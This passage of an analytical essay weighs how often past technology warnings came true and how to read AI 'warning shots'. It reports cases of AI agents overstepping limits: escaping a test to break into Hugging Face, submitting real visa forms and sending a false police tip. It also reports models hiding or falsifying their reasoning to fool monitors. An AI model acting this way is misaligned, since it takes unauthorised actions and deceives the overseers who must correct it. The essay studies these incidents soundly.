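which is about the same as eight weeks of covert persuasion aimed at everyone. It is also similar to the effect of political advertising, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts at less than one percentage point. That could still decide a close race, but rival campaigns could use chatbots too and partly cancel each other out.

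The chatbots' effect also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after five to ten months. If the voters in the example had their conversations that long before the election and the effect shrank by the same proportion, the average change would be about 0.15 points.

Altman was right that AI would become more persuasive than people, at least in writing, and it took less than three years. It is still unclear whether this will change politics on a large scale. The field experiment is evidence against the fear that a company could secretly cause such a change with a few hidden instructions. But it tested a deliberately restrained chatbot on a single issue, so it provides little evidence about a company that trained a model specifically to persuade, or about people who rely on one chatbot for years.

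### Eleven claims

| Warning | Claim | Verdict | Delay to first harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1966 | People become attached to simple chat programs | Came true | Below zero |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Such programs make normal people delusional | Undecided | At least 50 years |
| Wiener, 1960, and *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Machines satisfy the letter of a goal | Came true | At most 66 and 10 years |
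| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | AI makes digital attacks easier | Came true | About 1 year |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | AI brings new physical attacks | Undecided | At least 8 years |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | AI expands political surveillance and manipulation | Came true for surveillance | Below zero |
| OpenAI, 2019 | People will misuse GPT-2 | False alarm | None |
| Cole, 2017 | Deepfakes become a tool of sexual abuse | Came true | Below zero |
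| Chesney and Citron, 2018 | Deepfakes help fraudsters | Came true | Less than 1 year |
| Chesney and Citron, 2018 | Deepfakes swing elections | Undecided | At least 8 years |
| Altman, 2023 | Superhuman persuasion has strange outcomes | Undecided | At least 3 years |

Six of the eleven claims came true (55%), as did six of the seven that can be settled (86%). Two of these claims overlap, because the same voice fraud in 2019 confirmed both the digital forecast and the warning about deepfake fraud. Counting them as one lowers the rates to 50% and 83%.

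A different choice of warnings would change the result again. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists wrote to President Johnson that computers and automated machines would soon leave too few jobs. Unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969. Adding this false alarm to the eleven claims would lower the share that came true from 55% to 50%. Nobody knows how many other mistaken warnings about computers people have forgotten.

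### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

None of the eleven claims is about AI escaping human control and killing or disempowering everyone, which is the danger that worries many AI safety advocates most. Critics say these advocates have raised the alarm too often. At a *New York Times* event in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The journalist Kevin Roose, who chaired the discussion, said people were starting to discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

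Guo's comparison is weak. Some Victorian doctors feared that trains would drive passengers mad, but there is no sign that experts expected trains to destroy humanity. Much of the alarm about electricity was justified. In 1889 a New York lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of overhead wires in front of a crowd, and the public demanded that companies bury the wires. A closer parallel is the fear in 2008 that a new particle collider near Geneva would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists examined that idea and rejected it, but AI researchers have not agreed to reject the risk of extinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%.

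A few early predictions about AI did fail, as Roose's version requires. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, a forerunner of today's AI safety organisations, expected to build an AI more capable than humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. It didn't, although at the time it was describing a hope more than a danger. In November 2014 Elon Musk, who soon afterwards gave $10 million to AI safety research, wrote that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024 without a catastrophe, but he had not said what he meant by dangerous. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 also proved wrong, but it concerned spam and fake news rather than a global catastrophe.

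Advocates did not make some of the other predictions that critics attribute to them. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models did not say that existing models would cause a disaster. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction that gave no date. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that everyone would probably die if someone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, but nobody had built one yet. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.

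People often confuse a call for regulation with a prediction. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, although companies had already released such models without disaster. That threshold now looks too low, but proposing caution is not the same as claiming that the models will kill people. Advocates are still partly responsible for the confusion, because readers will take an extreme proposal as a sign of how much danger its author expects.

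Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software as if it were human and hides important questions. But he does not deny the events, and lists three major cases of agents that got out of their test environments and did things nobody had authorised.

How much the quiet years since 2023 should reassure us depends on what the person giving the warning had claimed. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, spread evenly over 50 years. Three years without one use up 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate should fall to

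(5 − 0.3) / (100 − 0.3) = 4.7%

If someone had instead said that a catastrophe was 90% likely by the end of 2026, we would now have good reason to distrust their forecasts. Roose's argument works against this kind of claim but not the first.

However, advocates who give no date deserve no more credit than Reynard for not having been refuted. They could help by saying what they expect to see before a catastrophe, and by when, so that outsiders can distinguish a patient forecaster from one who keeps moving the deadline.

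Warnings of takeover or extinction therefore remain undecided. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the attack on Hugging Face, includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their instructions and deceived someone. No agent in these cases was effective at disabling its monitors or erasing the evidence. The compilers judged that agents were still far from able to keep running if people made a determined effort to shut them down. This evidence covers only the agents of that time, and agents have improved quickly since.

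Past extinction warnings could not provide a fair success rate either. If one had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any existing list contains only false alarms, averted harms and open cases.

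## What AI warning shots can and cannot show

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released some radioactive gas and iodine. AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure, yet for decades afterwards nobody began building a new nuclear power plant in the United States. The accident helped to hold back the industry, but safety rules were already getting stricter and companies had already cancelled many planned plants.

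Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, meaning an event frightening enough to change policy but mild enough to leave time for the change.

### Warning shots, fire alarms and trigger events

AI Impacts quotes a strict definition of a warning shot as a global catastrophe that makes extinction less likely by leaving people more worried about the next one. The term is more often used loosely, to include even near misses. A fire alarm is an event, harmful or not, that creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that nobody will look foolish for doing so. A trigger event is a shocking, widely publicised incident that makes a social problem vivid. Three Mile Island was a trigger event, but a warning shot only in the looser sense.

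The response to such events often has little to do with how much harm they did.

| Event | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter rules, and no new US plants begun for decades |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths and a disputed estimate of 9,000 later ones | Italy closed its nuclear plants; governments agreed two treaties on nuclear accidents |
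| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Lasting damage to wildlife in Alaska | A US law phased in double hulls for tankers |
| Dolly, the cloned sheep, 1997 | None | Opposition to genetically modified organisms rose in Europe |
| Covid-19, which may have come from a laboratory | Millions of deaths | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

Dolly was a clone and had little to do with modified crops, so alarm about one technology can increase opposition to another. But mad cow disease was also in the news at the time, and AI Impacts links both events to the same rise in opposition, so nobody can tell how much Dolly contributed. The list shows that harm and response can occur without each other. But it includes only events that campaigners used to promote policies, so we can't use it to estimate how often an alarming event changes anything.

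### Will visible failures come first?

Some researchers expect AI to fail visibly before it can do irreversible damage. AI systems have uneven abilities, so a model that is excellent at hacking may be bad at covering its tracks and attempt something it can't finish. Developers also replace their models often, so a model with its own goals might act early and clumsily because its successor may not share those goals. If such failures are likely, companies and governments can decide now how they will respond to each kind, before panic or commercial pressure affects their judgment.

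The first half of this argument has held up well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and other cases followed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Twenty incomplete applications were submitted this way during Anthropic's tests in May and August, and the department processed none of them. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) cites an account that puts the number of incidents across the industry in the tens of thousands.

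The best objection is that people learn from a failure only if they can find its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the fire to its probable causes, including a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven Apollo missions that later set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers are more like alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the poison. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

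No one knows much about what happens inside a model, but investigators can still learn a lot about everything around it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that the limited investigations after some of these incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. A company can fix a security flaw in a test environment even if it can't explain why its model tried to escape.

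### Will anyone respond?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks warning shots will achieve little unless people already understand the danger. She imagines an AI system that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it concludes that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are arguing about whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

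A group of researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI has drawn on this worry to list eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. They doubt that an AI-assisted pandemic would meet all eight, even if it killed millions, because it might be impossible to prove that AI had contributed and governments might react by buying more AI to fight disease. The table applies their conditions to the attack on Hugging Face.

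| Condition | Did the Hugging Face attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Yes, it happened |
| It comes early enough to act on | Yes, if the most dangerous systems don't exist yet |
| People feel its effects | Barely; daily life went on as usual |
| It is sudden | Yes, OpenAI announced it on a single day |
| It is unexpected | For much of the public, but not for people who had warned of it |
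| People attribute it to AI | Yes, OpenAI blamed its own models |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly; some people drew the lesson that AI can also defend computers |
| A suitable policy is ready | Partly; there were proposals, but little agreement |

Politicians responded to the attack. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and two days later *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In October the White House said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents a day after a government task force began planning how companies should report them. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic, rather than an accident, was the main motive for a bipartisan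 Senate bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

But the bill has not become law, and the guidance is voluntary. In late September, Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* that governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting. The prediction that nobody would react was wrong, but the prediction that the reaction would be inadequate is still unresolved, partly because people disagree about what would be adequate. Elmore, for example, wants a pause in frontier development, which no government has imposed.

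The speed of the response is the best evidence against Elmore's pessimism, but it also supports her practical advice. Political scientists call sudden events that push a subject up the agenda "focusing events", and these help most when somebody has a proposal ready. GovAI and others had already been arguing for incident reporting, which Washington then started to build.

### Will the most dangerous systems give any warning?

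If Anyone Builds It is more pessimistic, arguing that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" because a system much cleverer than people would not make a clumsy attempt to seize power that its operators could stop at the last moment. The damage also would not have to grow in step with ability. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an ape a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a weaker system, and companies can draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to design a virus, developers might say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

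Evidence from weaker systems can still be useful if developers build the stronger ones in much the same way. A training method that rewards today's agents for cheating may well do the same for their successors. Investigators can also sometimes tell whether a weak system failed because it was incompetent, which greater ability may fix, or because it was good at pursuing the wrong goal, which greater ability may make worse.

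The view is also difficult to test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect visible failures to be ambiguous and the fatal one to come without warning, so the number of visible failures in a decade, whether high or low, would not count heavily against them. In August 2025 they supported their view by describing humanity's reaction to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug", which is no longer a good description after the bills and investigations of 2026. They did allow that weaker systems might cause alarm, and Soares has urged people to treat the July attack as a warning shot.

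### One event, several readings

The writer Gwern objects to waiting for a warning shot because a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to worry about AI after one may only be promising to worry once something has convinced them. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one person can conclude that disaster was close and another that the danger was exaggerated. People still disagree in this way about the nuclear near misses of the Cold War. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many found it funny because it could not carry out its threats.

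*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) collected reactions to the July attack that closely fit Gwern's description. Soares called for an end to making models smarter. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the attack a "wake-up call". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that the same abilities help defenders. He also said that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money, because investors infer that the models are powerful. Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

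A military near miss divided people in a similar way. According to *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified what was on board. A source told CNN that this "almost started a war". Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises an article in which Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, treat the case as proof that governments should worry about unreliable AI instead of superintelligence. Nobody had independently verified the story. If true, it is strong evidence that armies rely too much on chatbots, but it has almost no bearing on whether a very capable AI would obey them.

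People can disagree about an event without either side being irrational. As with hallmarks, what matters is how much more likely the event is if the danger is real. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance that developers are losing control of AI at 10%. Anna thinks an escape like the one in July had an 80% chance of happening within a year if they are losing control, and a 20% chance if they are not. The escape multiplies her odds by four, from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, so her estimate rises to

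4 / (4 + 9) = 31%

Ben thinks careless testing had an 80% chance of leading to an escape in either case, so his estimate stays at 10%. He has a point, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. They could settle part of their argument by finding out how often models escape when the safeguards are on.

The best answer to Gwern is to define the worrying events before they happen, as the American guidance does. Hoefer explains that an event is a "control incident" under the guidance if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Cases where an attacker tricked the agent do not count. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The visa applications look like a control incident under these rules,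 even though they seem comical.

Definitions fixed in advance can still be badly chosen. GovAI reports that California officials found the July attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's law. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the European Union's rules covered the attack but may not cover future incidents. Even a good definition only settles whether anything happened, so Anna and Ben could still disagree about how far to change their minds.

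### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, the US air traffic network, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency. US flights stopped for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the failures set off panic-buying.

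*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives a separate explanation for most of the failures. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and an Apple update went wrong. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

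Whether seven failures in seven days could be a coincidence depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one week in a year contains seven or more is as follows.

| Average number of newsworthy outages per week | Chance of at least one week with seven or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 83% |

Nobody has published how often outages of this size normally happen, and the rate depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. After flights have stopped across the country, they will report a sign-in problem at a hotel chain that they would have ignored a month earlier.

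The outages had one indirect connection to AI. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to repair them. The director of national intelligence said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not restart properly after these repairs. The outages are therefore good evidence that daily life depends on fragile software, and some evidence that AI now finds flaws faster than people can safely fix them. They are not evidence that AI systems are escaping human control. An official who treated them as a warning shot about rogue AI would look for the wrong remedy. Slower and better-tested repairs might have prevented the NSA's failure.

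### What lab employees fear

A week later, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

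This is an early warning, not a warning shot, because it consists of people's claims and beliefs. The underlying events are internal tests, and the companies have not released enough about them for outsiders to judge. The report is strong evidence that some people who have seen the models are seriously concerned. It is weaker evidence of how common that concern is, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Even thirty people would be only 1% of a staff of 3,000. The two dozen people may also be repeating what they heard in the same few meetings rather than reporting independent observations.

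The warning is more credible because its sources have access that outsiders lack, and because many employees would lose money if their company had to stop training. Public events also fit what the sources said. Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour. However, as Thickstun's remark suggests, a reputation for dangerous models can also attract investors.

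Neither company denied the problem in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the July attack supports this, since it began in a test. Outsiders could learn much more from knowing how many times the companies tested a model's containment, how often the model escaped, and whether independent testers got the same result.

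### Which past cases resemble AI

The rate at which past warnings came true applies to an AI harm only if that harm arises in a similar way. AI harms differ so much that no single set of past cases fits them all.

| Possible harm from AI | Closest past cases | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes some users ill | Drug side effects | The product changes every few months |
| Agents break rules or systems at work | Industrial accidents and air crashes | Investigators can't trace the cause inside the model |
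| Criminals and terrorists use AI | Cheap drones | Copying software costs almost nothing |
| AI escapes control and kills most people | Dangerous viruses in laboratories | A virus doesn't plan ways around the people who contain it |

Venning found that 37% of doubtful drug reports came true, which is an acceptable starting point for judging a psychiatrist's report about a chatbot. Neither that figure nor the failure of past doomsday predictions applies to the last row of the table, because none of those cases involved a technology that could pursue a goal despite resistance.

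The historical record would also contain no human extinction, however high the risk had been. Suppose ten earlier inventions each carried a 20% risk of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each risk were 1%, it would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An observer on another planet who saw us survive could conclude that the lower risk was more likely, but human historians would find no extinction in either case. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may reason like the distant observer, but either way, the absence of past extinctions is a poor reason for confidence.

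Unlike extinction, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it. No technology has accidentally caused a disaster of that size, and if such accidents were common, we would expect to know of one. This is useful evidence about technologies whose harm grows gradually, but less useful if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that dangerous AI would give people no smaller disaster to learn from.

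### Faster harm and slower responses

The delay between a technology's first use and its first harm may be much shorter for AI than for the technologies that make up most of the historical record. Factories took decades to adopt asbestos, which also took decades to kill people. An AI company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, and an agent can break into a computer within hours.

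Noticing the harm can still take months. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Ortutay reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics website on 18 June and that the prime minister announced it 14 weeks later, on 24 September. Companies may also have reason to write less down, because a plaintiff could use candid reports to prove what a company knew and when.

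Laws take even longer. If a government needs two years to pass and enforce a rule, and companies release a new generation of models every four months, six generations will appear before the rule takes effect. The rule may then cover systems that nobody uses any more, much as studies of analogue phones were of little use for judging digital ones. AI companies will be able to say that evidence about last year's model is out of date, just as asbestos managers could say that old figures reflected old conditions.

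AI also has the advantage that a company can switch off a model running on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall the asbestos in millions of buildings. The company can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the day after it disclosed that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. Companies can therefore respond within days if they want to, but a government that has to compel them may need years.

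### When an unlikely danger justifies action

Nobody has to believe that a warning is probably true in order to act on it. A simple rule is to act if

probability of harm > cost of action ÷ loss avoided

If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, the threshold for taking it is a 1/50, or 2%, chance that the warning is true. Someone who took the precaution for 50 warnings, each with a 2% chance of being true, would spend 50 units and expect to avoid one loss of 50, and so break even. This policy would not be foolish, even though about 49 of the 50 warnings would be false alarms.

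Under this rule, a warning shot matters if it raises someone's estimate of the chance of disaster above the threshold, for example by doubling it from 1.5% to 3%. Someone whose estimate is already 20% should act without waiting for a warning shot.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are much harder to agree on. If the precaution prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 4%. For critics who think the loss would be 5 rather than 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%, so two people who agree about the probability can still disagree about what to do. If extinction counts as a practically unlimited loss, the rule justifies any expense against any threat of it, however far-fetched, so the rule needs a minimum standard of evidence.

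People also disagree about the downsides of precautions. A pause in training might delay useful medicines, and the swine flu vaccine injured people who were never in danger from swine flu. If acting on a false alarm does 2 units of extra damage, acting makes sense only when 50*p* is greater than 1 + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. This raises the threshold for acting from 2% to 3/52, or about 5.8%.

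Cheaper measures can be worth taking at lower probabilities. If outside testing of unreleased models cost 0.05 units and prevented a tenth of the loss, or 5 units, it would be worth doing at any probability above 0.05/5, or 1%. The employees' fears could justify such testing even if they fell far short of justifying a permanent halt.

Lost trust is the hardest effect of false alarms to include, because it weakens the response to later warnings. Suppose each false alarm makes people 10% less likely to follow the next precaution. After seven false alarms, only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the original response remains. The same precaution then prevents about 24 units of loss instead of 50, so the threshold for acting rises from 2% to 4.2%. A campaigner who blames every outage on rogue AI makes it harder to justify acting on a better-founded warning later.
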